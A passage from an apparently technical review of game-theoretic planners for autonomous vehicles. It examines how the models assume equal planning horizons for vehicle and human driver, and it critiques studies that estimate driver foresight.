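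These runs show that the strategic values can help when a person, rather than an optimiser, produces the other car's movements. They are weaker evidence about interaction, because the researchers recorded the driver's path with the hierarchical controller and replayed it against the half-second one, so the driver could not react to the truck during the replay. They report similar results when they recorded the driver with the half-second controller first.

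The truck's helpfulness also depends heavily on an extra penalty that Stefansson and colleagues included in its reward function for a collision between the driver and the oncoming car. They warn that without this penalty, the truck might try to block the driver by closing the gap. Planning further ahead would then make the truck more dangerous, because it could predict the driver's attempt and close the gap sooner.

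### Later planners with two levels

Many later planners also separate a long, rough calculation from a short, precise one, but fewer use a game at the upper level. In *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026), an optimiser chooses an overtaking manoeuvre and passes a rough sideways path to a faster controller. In *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026), the vehicle predicts the other cars' possible manoeuvres, discards the unlikely ones and plans a path that is safe with high probability against the rest. The racing planners that Lin and Tian survey do use a game at the upper level, but it passes down a series of target points instead of values. A table of values helps more when the driver does something unexpected, because it shows how good the alternative routes are instead of committing the lower level to one.

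*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) connects the two levels in both directions. The upper level is a leader-follower game in which two racing cars take turns choosing how far to move sideways. For each sequence of moves that the search tries, the lower level computes a Nash equilibrium between detailed paths. Those paths determine who ends up ahead and whether the defending car broke a fair-racing rule, such as the one against moving across to block more than once. The upper level uses the result as the payoff for that sequence. The long-range values therefore come from realistic paths rather than simplified motion, but the planner has to solve a trajectory game for every sequence it scores.

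Another way to keep realistic motion is to solve the long games in advance and train a neural network on the results. Kim, Zhu and colleagues did this for two cars at an intersection without signals in *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024). They solved about 2,000 simultaneous-move games of 20 seconds for each of eight route combinations, and trained a network to predict how far the two cars would get in total. They used that prediction as the terminal value in a planner with a 1-second horizon.

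In at least 97 of 100 simulated runs of each combination, the planner kept finding collision-free plans to the end. A planner that simply valued progress did so in 0 to 95 runs, depending on the combination. When two cars turned left from opposite directions, the progress-based planner ended in gridlock every time, while the planner with learned values never did. But both cars used the same values and shared their plans, and the games rewarded their combined progress. None of this holds for a human driver, so the result is mainly relevant to vehicles that communicate.

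Hamze and colleagues use trial and error in simulated traffic, rather than a game, to learn their truck's terminal values. The other cars in the simulation react to the truck according to standard driving rules. The planner predicts only that each nearby car will keep its lane and its current acceleration. The results below come from 100 episodes per setting, with steps of 0.4 seconds. Lower costs are better.

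| Steps planned | Collisions, no terminal value | Cost | Collisions, learned value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 234,519 | 0% | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 1,769 | 0% | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 830 | 0% | 329 |
| 4 | 0% | 1,259 | 0% | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 754 | 1% | 1,872 |

The learned value prevents the collisions that occur with a one-step plan, but planning a second step also prevents them. It also lowers the cost at short horizons, with the best result at three steps. Costs varied so much between episodes that the difference between 329 and 754 is not conclusive. The truck with learned values also drove more slowly, at about 21 metres per second compared with 22.6. Still, the experiment suggests that a vehicle can get useful long-range values without solving a game, if the simulated drivers it learns from react as real ones do.

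### More cars, other roads and slower reactions

Fisac and colleagues limit their planner to two players because the computation grows exponentially with the number of cars. A third car that can change lanes adds three numbers to the strategic state. At the resolution of the larger table, this increases the number of states by a factor of 18,900, from 226,800 to about 4.3 billion. Di and Shi mention another test of the planner that adds a slow truck to the road, but the game is still between one vehicle and one driver.

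In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) limit the number of players in the game. Their vehicle uses a graph of who affects whom to select a few road users as players and ignores the rest. "Hierarchical" in the title refers to the arrangement of players, not to long and short planning horizons, so the method could in principle choose the players for a planner like that of Fisac and colleagues.

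The tables also apply to only one kind of road. The strategic state contains only the distance between the two cars, so it leaves out the end of an on-ramp, which makes a merge urgent. Adding the distance to the end of the lane, with 50 grid points, would increase the larger table to 11.3 million states. That is still manageable, but curves, roundabouts and intersections would each need a separate table, as would drivers with different rewards. Fisac and colleagues computed their tables in advance, but they expect faster parallel hardware to make it possible to compute them while driving, because the calculation for each state within a time step is independent of the others.

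The strategic game's simplified motion model can overvalue a state. At 30 metres per second, a car pointing 5 degrees to the left moves sideways at 2.6 metres per second. The strategic game leaves out heading, so in the game the car can stop drifting immediately. A real car needs time to straighten out, and in half a second it would drift across more than a third of a lane. The tactical level models the turn correctly, but only up to the end of its plan. It may therefore choose a final state whose strategic value is too high because the car can't straighten out in time.

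The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* identifies modeling the follower as the main difficulty in hierarchical game planning, and lists the driver's response delay among the things the model must capture. In the strategic game, the driver responds to the vehicle's action within the same half-second step. A driver who takes a second to react is responding to what the vehicle did two steps earlier, which the table doesn't record. Including this delay would require adding the vehicle's last two actions to every state.

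## Where equal planning horizons enter the models and what they distort

A driver with no reaction delay can still respond late if the reason to respond lies beyond the driver's planning horizon. Suppose an autonomous vehicle is about to merge in front of a driver. In second one, the driver can give way by lifting off the accelerator, with a penalty of 2. In second two, giving way takes firm braking, with a penalty of 4. In second three, the driver has no choice but to brake hard, with a penalty of 6.

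Giving way costs a driver 2 now or 4 one second later, and never giving way costs 6 in the third second. A driver who plans three seconds ahead compares all three costs and gives way at once. A driver who plans only two seconds ahead doesn't count the 6, so not giving way appears to cost 0, and the driver waits. One second later, the third second is within the planning horizon, and the driver gives way at a cost of 4 to avoid the cost of 6.

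| Driver looks ahead | Costs in view at the start | Gives way in | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2, or 0 for waiting | Second three | 6 |
| 2 seconds | 2 or 4, or 0 for waiting | Second two | 4 |
| 3 seconds or more | 2, 4 or 6 | Second one | 2 |

These drivers all have the same costs and choose without error, differing only in their planning horizon. Most game models of driving cannot represent that difference because they use one horizon for both the vehicle and the driver.

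### Four things called a horizon

The planning horizon is how far ahead a player counts rewards. People also use "horizon" loosely for how often a player replans, how strongly it discounts the future, and how much of the other player's plan it foresees. These can vary independently.

Replanning is the easiest to separate. The driver model in *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020) uses a receding horizon, as does the two-second driver in the example. If this driver kept to the first plan for its full two seconds, they would reach second three without having given way and incur a penalty of 6. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) compares its risk-threshold model with human drivers. In one human trial and one simulated trial, a driver held the initial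 speed for about a second before accelerating. In the model, this delay comes from the driver's tolerance of risk, although it looks like short foresight.

Discounting shrinks future costs gradually instead of cutting them off. Suppose the driver in the example sees all three seconds but multiplies a cost by δ for each second of delay. Giving way at once is best if 2 is less than both 4δ and 6δ², which holds when δ is above about 0.58. A driver with a lower δ waits, and waits again in second two, because 6δ is less than 4 whenever δ is below 0.67. So no discount factor makes the driver give way in second two, as the two-second driver does. The difference arises because a driver who discounts knows about the later cost from the start but gives it less weight, while a driver with a short horizon learns of it late.

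Foresight of the other agent's plan matters most for these models. A driver may care about the next five seconds and still not give way early, because nothing yet suggests that the autonomous vehicle will merge. This driver's behavior looks the same as that of a driver with a short planning horizon.

### Where the shared horizon sits in each model

In Sadigh's leader-follower planner, the vehicle chooses actions for N steps, and the driver's reply maximises a sum of rewards over the same N steps. Similarly, the 2025 planner by He and colleagues predicts a driver action for every step of the vehicle's plan.

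The models use equal horizons partly for computational reasons. The vehicle can't compute its own reward at step N without knowing where the driver will be by then. If the driver's reward stopped at an earlier step M, the driver's actions after M would have no effect on R_H, so their rows in the matrix ∂²R_H/∂u_H² would contain only zeros. The matrix would then have no inverse, which Sadigh's formula needs to calculate how the driver's plan responds to the vehicle's. The planner would have to get the driver's later actions from some other rule. If the driver looked further ahead than the vehicle, the vehicle would have no plan for the later steps.

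The simultaneous-move model also assumes equal planning horizons, because it gives both players a common end time. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) sets out a general game in which a robot and a person both add up their rewards to the same final step T. The 2026 survey by Rahmani and colleagues still uses a single "interaction horizon". Potential games also depend on the common end time, because they require the collision term to be the same for both cars, and it won't be if the vehicle adds it up over five seconds and the driver over two.

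The hierarchical planner of Fisac and colleagues introduces equal planning horizons in the first lines of its algorithm, which set both players' values to zero at the same final step. At any point in the game, the vehicle and the driver therefore plan over the same remaining time, which shrinks as the game goes on. With one second left, the simulated driver considers only that second, whereas a real driver who looks five seconds ahead will still do so four seconds later. The planner takes its terminal values from the start of the game, when both players have the full five seconds, but these values depend on what the players do later, when they look less far ahead.

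Di and Shi observe that transport engineers usually model autonomous vehicles as human drivers who react faster and "see" farther, while robotics researchers usually model both kinds of vehicle as intelligent agents, without distinguishing them. Seeing farther here means having more information rather than planning further ahead, so the transport models don't establish how long each player's planning horizon should be. They are, however, based on the idea that the horizons might differ.

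### The 2025 criticism and the usual defence

Wang, Fang and Zhang, in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* (2025), object that the underactuated-system model, citing *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh et al., 2018), gives human-driven and autonomous vehicles identical decision-making horizons. The criticism describes the model's equations correctly.

The defence is that the horizon is short enough for a driver to tell fairly well what the vehicle is about to do. If the driver expects the vehicle to keep its current speed and direction, but it starts accelerating sideways at 1 metre per second squared, the driver's prediction is off by about 12 centimetres after half a second and 50 centimetres after one second. After two seconds the error is 2 metres, more than half the width of a lane. Because the error grows with the square of the time, the defence is good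 for a horizon of half a second, doubtful for two seconds and very weak for five.

The defence also doesn't quite address the criticism, because it gives a reason to believe that the driver foresees the vehicle's plan for N steps, but not that the driver stops caring about what happens after step N. If the vehicle plans only one second ahead, many drivers probably look further ahead than the model allows.

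Wang and colleagues' own model gives the driver a shorter horizon than the vehicle, but still assumes that the driver knows the vehicle's true actions within that horizon. They cite the 2018 paper as having shown that people can do this, which seems too strong. Sadigh's planner assumed it, and the experiments with human drivers tested whether people reacted in the intended direction, not how many seconds of the vehicle's plan they could predict. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, make a similar assumption about a driver following another car, and cite the 2016 paper by Sadigh and colleagues for it. Through such citations, an assumption that was reasonable for one planner with a short horizon has begun to look like a finding.

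### Too short for the vehicle or too long for the driver

If the vehicle and the driver must share a horizon, the designer faces a dilemma. With a two-second horizon and no terminal value, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second towards the end of a ramp starts to account for the end only when it is 40 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes uncomfortably hard braking of 5 metres per second squared. With a five-second horizon, the vehicle accounts for the end from 100 metres away and could stop at 2 metres per second squared. The two-second planner that failed to overtake in Fisac and colleagues' tests probably had a similar problem.

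When the planning horizons are equal, a five-second horizon for the vehicle also gives the driver five seconds of foresight. In the leader-follower model with open-loop plans, the driver then has to know the vehicle's steering and braking five seconds in advance. Sadigh acknowledged that driving on real roads would need a longer horizon, and each second added for this reason weakens the original defence of that assumption.

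Fisac and colleagues avoid part of the dilemma because their feedback game doesn't require the driver to foresee a whole path. But the driver still weighs consequences over the same five seconds as the vehicle, and in the yielding example the equal horizon alone produces the wrong prediction.

The dilemma comes from using one number for two purposes. Researchers in the same group had already separated these purposes in another task. Dragan describes a robot that hands a person an object to put down somewhere. The person picks whatever grip is comfortable at that moment, while the robot plans for the whole task and holds the object so that a comfortable grip will also work for putting it down there.

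### What a vehicle gets wrong about a two-second driver

Suppose the vehicle in the yielding example plans five seconds ahead and assumes the driver does too, but the driver looks only two seconds ahead. The vehicle predicts that the driver will give way in the first second. For simplicity, assume the driver gives way by braking at 2 metres per second squared, no matter when the braking starts, and the vehicle's speed stays constant.

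| Time from the start | Extra gap the vehicle expects | Extra gap it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 m | 0 m |
| 2 seconds | 4 m | 1 m |
| 3 seconds | 9 m | 4 m |

If the vehicle planned to cross the lane line after two seconds and needed 4 extra metres to do it, it is 3 metres short. A late reaction causes the same kind of shortfall, but faster reactions wouldn't prevent this one, because the driver could have braked in the first second and saw no reason to.

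Replanning will usually catch the missing gap before the vehicle moves over. It can also lead the vehicle to the wrong conclusion about the driver. Say the vehicle starts out 80 per cent sure that the driver is willing to give way, and its model predicts that a willing driver will do so in second one nine times out of ten. An unwilling driver never does. After one second without any braking, the probability that the driver is willing falls to

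0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.29

So the vehicle gives up on the merge and slows down just as the driver notices the problem and brakes, and neither car uses the gap. The vehicle's model has categories for willing and unwilling drivers but none for a willing driver who hasn't looked that far ahead yet.

The same mistake can get into the driver's reward when researchers learn it from recordings. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, sets the planning horizon at 5 seconds without estimating it from the drivers. Suppose the recordings show a driver who gives way in second two every time. A model with a five-second horizon compares all three plans from the start, at costs of 2, 4 and 6. Under the quantal choice rule with precision λ, the probability it gives to the observed plan is

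exp(−4λ) / (exp(−2λ) + exp(−4λ) + exp(−6λ)) = 1 / (exp(2λ) + 1 + exp(−2λ))

This is largest at λ = 0, where it equals one third. The best fit is therefore a driver who picks among the three plans at random, although the real driver did the same thing every time for a consistent reason. If the method can also adjust the costs, it will probably instead overestimate how much this driver dislikes yielding early. Either error carries over to other scenes, where the driver might be quite predictable.

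### Underrating the driver's foresight

A designer might respond by assuming that drivers are short-sighted, because this is often the cautious choice. If the vehicle's model assumes a two-second horizon and the driver looks five seconds ahead, the driver gives way a second earlier than predicted. The vehicle can use the unexpected gap in its next round of planning, so the error delays it by about a second.

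This error can do more harm in other cases. Say the driver in the example can also speed up, but only in the first second, and get past before the vehicle arrives, at a cost of 1. A driver who looks three seconds ahead prefers this to giving way at a cost of 2, and accelerates. A driver who looks two seconds ahead still does nothing in the first second, because doing nothing appears to cost nothing. A vehicle that underestimates how far ahead the driver looks therefore predicts a steady speed followed by braking, and it may start to move towards a space that the driver is about to occupy.

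Overestimating or underestimating the driver's foresight can lead the vehicle to plan around space it won't have. Which error is worse depends on what else the driver could do with an early warning.

### How far ahead drivers look

*Towards Assessing the Human Trajectory Planning Horizon* points out that researchers cannot measure a person's planning horizon directly and have to infer it from where the person looks, how smoothly they move, or which horizon makes a model fit their behaviour.

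Gaze measurements give the most precise numbers. Researchers convert the point on the road where a driver is looking into a time headway, the time the car will take to reach that point at its present speed. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, recorded this in a driving simulator on an oval track with tight bends, at a constant 8 metres per second. Participants looked an average of 2.0 seconds ahead (about 16 metres) when they steered, and about 2.2 seconds ahead when the car steered itself.

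The average combines two kinds of glance. According to Mole and colleagues, earlier studies found that glances that guide steering mostly land 1 to 3 seconds ahead, while occasional look-ahead fixations land further away and accompany decisions about later obstacles or turnings. *Gaze Strategies in Driving* reports that gaze falls mainly 1 to 2 seconds ahead in both real and simulated driving.

The two-second figure describes how people follow a bend, since the simulated track had no other cars and the drivers controlled only the steering. It should not be read as a planning horizon. A driver can learn from one glance that a lane ends in five seconds, then plan for it while looking somewhere else. Drivers can also fail to foresee what a merging vehicle will do even while looking straight at it.

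The other approach is to fit the horizon to behaviour. *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* reports that a horizon of 1 to 3 seconds works well across many traffic conditions, and that calibrating the model on traffic video pointed to the same range. This is useful for building a simulator, but the range is where one particular model behaves sensibly, and another model might need a different one.

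Ozkan and Ma went furthest in treating the horizon as something to learn. One person drove each of nine car-following scenarios 30 times in a simulator. They cut the recordings into 12-second segments and fitted each segment with horizons of 2, 3 and 4 seconds, learning separate reward weights for each horizon. For each segment, they kept the horizon for which the learning procedure had converged most closely. The proportions of 2-, 3- and 4-second horizons they kept differed between scenarios, and they concluded that drivers' cognitive resources change over time.

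The evidence for that conclusion is thin, since it comes from one driver and three candidate horizons. In the training example that Ozkan and Ma show, the model could come close to the recorded speeds with any of the three horizons once the weights had adjusted, which suggests that the data barely distinguish them. Ozkan and Ma also don't compare the prediction errors with those of a fixed-horizon model, so it is hard to say how much the varying horizon helped. Their criticism of fixed-horizon models, including Sadigh's 2016 planner, is still reasonable, because there is no particular reason why a person should look equally far ahead in a traffic jam and on an open road.

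*Towards Assessing the Human Trajectory Planning Horizon* suggests that planning horizons may vary because complicated surroundings take up attention and leave less for planning. If so, drivers will look least far ahead in dense traffic, where the autonomous vehicle most needs someone to make room. Behavior in simple scenes is also hard to interpret. In the merging simulator of Siebinga and colleagues, where each driver had only one other car to watch, one driver in a pair usually braked as soon as they had control of the car. The other barely acted, perhaps because they planned less far ahead or because the first driver had already resolved the conflict.

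Together, these studies make it plausible that many drivers plan one to three seconds ahead most of the time and further when something prompts them. None measured how far ahead a driver considers another car's response, the quantity the game models need.

### When equal horizons are harmless

A model that assumes equal horizons can still predict a driver correctly when the real horizons differ, as long as nothing in the time between them would change what the driver does now. In the yielding example, a vehicle that looks five seconds ahead correctly predicts every driver who looks at least three seconds ahead, because nothing in seconds four and five changes the driver's choice.

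Assuming equal planning horizons often distorts nothing. In steady car-following, the next five seconds look much like the next two, and a driver who keeps a comfortable gap will do about the same with either horizon. This may be why Ozkan and Ma could fit the same recording with three different horizons. The order of the penalties over time also matters. If giving way carried a penalty of 6 in second one, 4 in second two and 2 in second three, drivers with horizons of one, two and three seconds would all wait until second three. A difference in horizon changes behavior when acting early carries a small penalty and delaying carries a large one, as it does near the end of a ramp.

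Assuming the wrong planning horizon for the driver also does little harm if the vehicle doesn't rely on the prediction. A vehicle that merges only after the driver has visibly slowed will lose some time if the driver plans only two seconds ahead, but it won't run out of room. Replanning also protects the vehicle as long as it can still abandon the merge. With ten metres of ramp left it can't, and a one-second error in predicting when the driver will brake may then determine whether there is a gap.

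## Models in which the two players look ahead different distances

If an autonomous vehicle plans five seconds ahead and the driver only two, the vehicle has to predict what the driver will do in the last three seconds, for which the driver has no plan yet. A model with unequal horizons therefore needs a rule for how the player with the shorter horizon acts after it ends. Game theorists have proposed several such rules, mostly for games unrelated to driving.

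### Players who forecast a fixed number of moves

*Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) studies two players who take turns forever. Player 1 forecasts the n₁ moves that follow its own, and player 2 forecasts n₂ moves. *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) explains that a forecast lists the moves that would follow each action a player could take now. The player picks the action with the highest discounted average payoff over those moves. In an (n₁, n₂)-solution, both players choose this way and all their forecasts are correct, even those for actions they don't take.

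The short-sighted player ignores payoffs beyond its horizon, even though both players keep acting after that point. *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game* (Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz, 2013) summarises two reasons for this. Players can't base a choice on moves they can't predict, and when the same situation keeps repeating, the average over the next few periods is a good guide to the rest. The second reason doesn't hold near the end of a ramp, where the seconds just beyond the driver's horizon are very different from those within it.

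Jehiel proved that these solutions always exist and that the forecasts repeat in a cycle. Because of the cycle, longer foresight does not necessarily help a player. Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz argue that it does help in dominoes, where the game ends and each move leaves fewer choices. A merge is more like dominoes in this respect.

In Jehiel's model, players also forecast their own later moves correctly, which changes the prediction for the two-second driver in the earlier yielding example. That driver waited because holding out seemed to have no cost, then gave way a second later at a cost of 4 instead of 2. A driver with correct forecasts would know from the start that waiting leads to giving way in second two. Both costs fall within the two-second horizon, so this driver gives way at once. Late yielding therefore requires both a short horizon and a wrong forecast of the driver's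 own next decision.

Jehiel argues that players can learn to forecast correctly. Each starts with a finite set of possible forecasting rules, acts on the most plausible one, and downgrades rules whose predictions fail. Players also make occasional random mistakes, which show them what follows actions they would otherwise never take. As the mistakes become very rare, play settles into an (n₁, n₂)-solution. But this learning happens within one long game against the same opponent, and a merge lasts only a few seconds, so drivers could at best learn how other cars typically behave.

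Two extensions make the theory fit traffic better. In *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel, 1998), players have a vague idea of what comes after the horizon instead of none. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) makes players uncertain about how far ahead their opponents can see, as an autonomous vehicle would be about a human driver.

### Planning against a short-sighted opponent

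Kroer and Sandholm (2019), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, pit a fully rational player against one who looks k moves ahead. An evaluation function scores the positions at the limit of the second player's lookahead, as in a chess program, and these scores serve as terminal values. The limited-lookahead player chooses the action with the best expected score, assuming good play up to that limit. A few moves later, this player can see further into the game and may change plans.

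The two-second driver in the yielding example fits this description if the evaluation function scores every position 0. If it instead gives −6 when the driver has not given way by the end of second two, the driver compares totals of −2, −4 and −6 and gives way at once, even though the horizon is still two seconds. To predict a driver, a vehicle therefore needs to model both how far ahead the driver looks and what the driver roughly expects after that.

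A good evaluation function can make up for a short horizon. In experiments with two recreational games, Kroer and Sandholm found that the short-sighted player often did as well as theory allows when its evaluation function used scores from an equilibrium of the full game. They also give a counterexample in which such scores are not enough.

Kroer and Sandholm focus on strategies that the rational player commits to in advance, as in a leader-follower game. The short-sighted player would have to reason about the whole game to work out a Nash equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption of limited lookahead. This is a reasonable argument for using the leader-follower model when the driver is short-sighted, but the driver must still know the vehicle's strategy as far ahead as the driver can see.

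The best commitment is easy to compute if the opponent observes every move, looks one move ahead, and breaks ties by a fixed rule or against the leader. If the opponent looks two moves ahead, or breaks ties in the leader's favour, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The leader also has to know the opponent's evaluation function, and Kroer and Sandholm warn that a leader who gets it wrong may be exploited instead.

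### Unequal horizons that both players know

Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster Forming of Multiagent Systems in Rolling Horizon Games with Non-uniform Horizons*, give an explicit rule for the time after the shorter horizon. In their game, an attacker jams links in a communication network and a defender tries to restore them. At each step the attacker moves first, and both players replan as the game goes on. In one example, the attacker plans three steps ahead and the defender two, and each knows the other's horizon. The attacker works backwards:

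1. In step three, where the defender has no plan, the attacker assumes that the defender will choose whatever is worst for the attacker.
2. In step two, the attacker predicts the defender's reply from the defender's own utility, which ends there. It then chooses its own action with step three in mind.
3. In step one, it predicts a defender who believes that the attacker also looks only two steps ahead.

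The attacker can therefore reproduce the defender's reasoning, including its mistakes. The defender can't foresee moves that the attacker makes because of step three, so it may waste energy on links that the attacker leaves alone. Replanning more often is a separate advantage, because it lets a player change course while the other is still carrying out an old plan.

The rule for step three suits the attacker and defender because they want opposite things. In a merge, it would describe a driver whose only aim is to make things go badly for the vehicle, and the vehicle would probably never merge. A more natural rule is to simulate the driver replanning. At each future step, the vehicle would work out what a driver who plans two seconds ahead would do from there. In the yielding example, this correctly predicts that the driver gives way in second two. But it takes much more computation. With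 a five-second plan in steps of 0.1 seconds, the vehicle would have to solve 50 short driver problems for every candidate plan, while Sadigh's planner solves one.

### A vehicle that predicts a short-sighted driver

*Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* applies unequal horizons directly to an autonomous vehicle and a human driver. In this model by Wang, Fang and Zhang, the driver looks N steps ahead and tries to maximise

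r_H(t) + r_H(t + 1) + … + r_H(t + N − 1)

The driver's actual action is the best one plus a random error with mean μ_H and variance σ_H². The vehicle looks L steps ahead, where L is meant to be larger than N, and maximises

Σ(i = 0 to L − 1) γ^i r_A(t + i) + γ^L Q̂

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and Q̂ is a terminal value that the vehicle updates as it learns. The rewards depend on the driver's future actions, each of which the vehicle predicts with some error.

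The vehicle's calculation doesn't depend on N. After the first N steps, the driver keeps choosing new actions and the vehicle keeps predicting them. Wang and colleagues specify how the prediction errors are distributed, but not how the vehicle makes its predictions.

The driver in this model knows the vehicle's true actions for the next N steps. If N is more than 1, this is a strong assumption, because the driver would have to know actions that the vehicle hasn't chosen yet. The vehicle replans at every step, so its next action depends partly on what the driver does now.

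### How far ahead the vehicle should look

The paper's main result is an upper limit on how much reward the vehicle loses compared with the best it could do against this driver. The loss has two sources.

One source of error is the terminal value. If it is wrong by μ_v on average, the error enters the plan after L steps with weight γ^L, so looking further ahead reduces its effect.

The other is prediction error. To measure its effect, Wang and colleagues define U_l as the value of a plan when the first l steps follow the real traffic and the rest follow the vehicle's predictions. U_0 then relies on predictions throughout and U_L on none. The difference between them is a sum of small changes:

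U_L − U_0 = (U_1 − U_0) + (U_2 − U_1) + … + (U_L − U_(L−1))

Each change replaces one predicted step with a real one. Its size depends on how far the predicted state is from the real one, written √E(l), and on how much reward is at stake. With R_max as the largest reward in one step and V_max as the largest total value, the result is

loss ≤ γ^L μ_v + Σ(l = 1 to L) (V_max + l R_max) γ^l √E(l)

The paper assumes that predictions get worse with time, so the error at step t has mean tμ_A and variance tσ_A². Adding up steps 1 to l multiplies both by 1 + 2 + … + l = l(l + 1)/2. In one dimension,

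E(l) = μ_A² [l(l + 1)/2]² + σ_A² l(l + 1)/2

and the first term disappears if the errors are unbiased.

Take γ = 0.9, μ_v = 5, V_max = 10 and R_max = 1, with unbiased errors and σ_A = 0.01. The columns are rounded separately:

| Steps planned (L) | Terminal-value term | Prediction term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 0.27 | 4.32 |
| 3 | 3.64 | 0.50 | 4.14 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 0.79 | 4.07 |
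| 5 | 2.95 | 1.13 | 4.09 |

The bound is lowest with a horizon of four steps. Adding step l lowers the bound as long as (1 − γ)μ_v is greater than γ(V_max + l R_max)√E(l). The left side is 0.5 for every step, while the right side is 0.40 for the fourth step and 0.52 for the fifth. If σ_A doubles to 0.02, the best horizon falls to two steps.

A constant bias of 0.01 without any random scatter also reduces the best horizon to two steps. Over five steps, a bias grows 15-fold and scatter only about fourfold. Unequal horizons can produce such a bias, because a vehicle that overestimates how far ahead a driver looks will tend to expect braking too early.

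Wang and colleagues describe the rise beyond the best horizon as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that optimising too hard for a stand-in eventually harms the goal it represents. The trade-off is believable. For instance, Hamze and colleagues' truck had more collisions when it simulated traffic further beyond the end of its plan.

The formula is less reliable as a guide to actual numbers because it gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the horizon with the lowest limit may not have the lowest loss. The derivation in the appendix also contains two more terms, R_max(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ) and γ^L V_max, which disappear in the last line without explanation. In the example they add up to 10 at every horizon, which is the most the vehicle could lose, so a bound that included them would not rule out any possible loss.

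The paper's plots don't settle the question either. According to the text, a longer horizon helps at first and then hurts. But with the parameter values listed for its plot, the bound rises with every added step. In the first of the five settings, planning one step ahead instead of none reduces the terminal-value term by 1.5 but adds about 12 in prediction error.

### The driver's losses and the missing comparison

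For the driver, Wang and colleagues bound the regret, the average reward lost by not choosing the best action:

R_H ≤ s_max M σ_H² + (s_max + λ_H)‖μ_H‖²

Here s_max reflects how steeply the reward changes with the driver's own action, M is the size of the action space, and λ_H depends on how large the best action is. Both scatter and bias in the driver's choices raise the bound, which doesn't shrink over repeated interactions because this driver never learns.

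The proof covers only N = 1, where the driver considers only the present step. It also assumes that the driver's reward is the sum of a term that depends on the state and the vehicle's action and a term that depends only on the driver's action. Under these assumptions, the driver's best action is the same whatever the vehicle does. The theorem therefore describes the loss caused by a driver's errors, but not how a short-sighted driver responds to a vehicle.

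In the experiments, the researchers calculated the bounds for different parameter values, without any real or simulated driving. Reducing the vehicle's average prediction error from 0.4 to 0.2 lowered the combined bound for both players from about 4,000 to 1,800. The paper calls this a 30 per cent reduction, but it is 55 per cent. Halving the error in the terminal value lowered the bound only from 51.41 to 51.38.

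Whether better predictions or better terminal values help more depends on the parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that better predictions help more, but in the four-step example above, halving the terminal-value error lowers the bound by 1.64, while halving σ_A lowers it by 0.39.

The experiments don't include equal horizons as a baseline, and they couldn't with these formulas, because none of them contains N. The paper criticises earlier models for giving both players the same horizon, but it doesn't measure the effect of that assumption. A direct test would simulate a driver who looks two seconds ahead and compare a vehicle that assumes this horizon with one that assumes five seconds.

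### Estimating foresight from motion

On the road, a vehicle would have to estimate how far-sighted each driver is. Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, do this with discount factors. Their road users play an open-loop Nash game in which each one, i, minimises

J_i = Σ(t = 1 to T) γ_i^t C_i(t)

where C_i(t) is the cost at step t. At γ_i = 1, every moment counts equally, and lower values make a road user more short-sighted. Each has a separate γ_i, but all share the same final step T.

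The method starts with a guess at the discount factors and other unknowns, such as where each road user is heading. It solves the game and compares the resulting paths with the observed ones. It then differentiates the players' optimality conditions, much as Sadigh did with the driver's reply, to calculate how small changes in the guess would alter the equilibrium. Finally, it adjusts the guess and repeats the process, for at most 500 rounds.

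Armstrong and colleagues compared this method with a version that fixes every discount factor at 1. One test used two simulated delivery robots that cross paths at a crosswalk. The other used a recording, about 6.5 seconds long, of two cars and two pedestrians at an intersection in Aachen, Germany. They generated 2,500 noisy versions of the observations for each scene. On average, estimating foresight reduced the error in the paths by over 33 per cent.

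These results are promising, but the evidence is narrower than 2,500 versions might suggest, because all the real-world versions come from a single encounter. The researchers had made the delivery robots short-sighted, so a baseline that assumes full foresight was almost bound to do worse. Adding an adjustable number for each road user can also improve the fit even if that number doesn't measure foresight. The paper defines error as a squared distance, so a 33 per cent reduction in error makes the typical deviation only about 18 per cent smaller.

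In a third test, a simulated vehicle turned left among three other cars. It estimated their foresight from their motion over the previous second and planned one second ahead. In all 50 runs, the vehicle stayed more than 6 metres from every other car. Armstrong and colleagues report no baseline for this test, so the result shows that a planner can use the method, but not that estimating foresight made the vehicle safer.

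The discount factors can't always be inferred from the motion. In the crosswalk game, many pairs of discount factors produced nearly the same paths, as long as the two robots' values were similar and above about 0.5. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that favours far-sighted estimates, so the result depends partly on this assumption. The discount factors of two cars that approach an intersection symmetrically might be just as hard to infer.

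### A discount factor is not a cut-off

With steps of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor of 0.9, a cost one second away has a weight of 0.35, and a cost two seconds away has a weight of 0.12. The weights never reach zero, although Armstrong and colleagues describe an effective horizon beyond which costs no longer influence the choice. The weights also depend on the step length. With the 0.24-second steps of the Aachen recording, the same discount factor gives a cost one second away a weight of 0.64.

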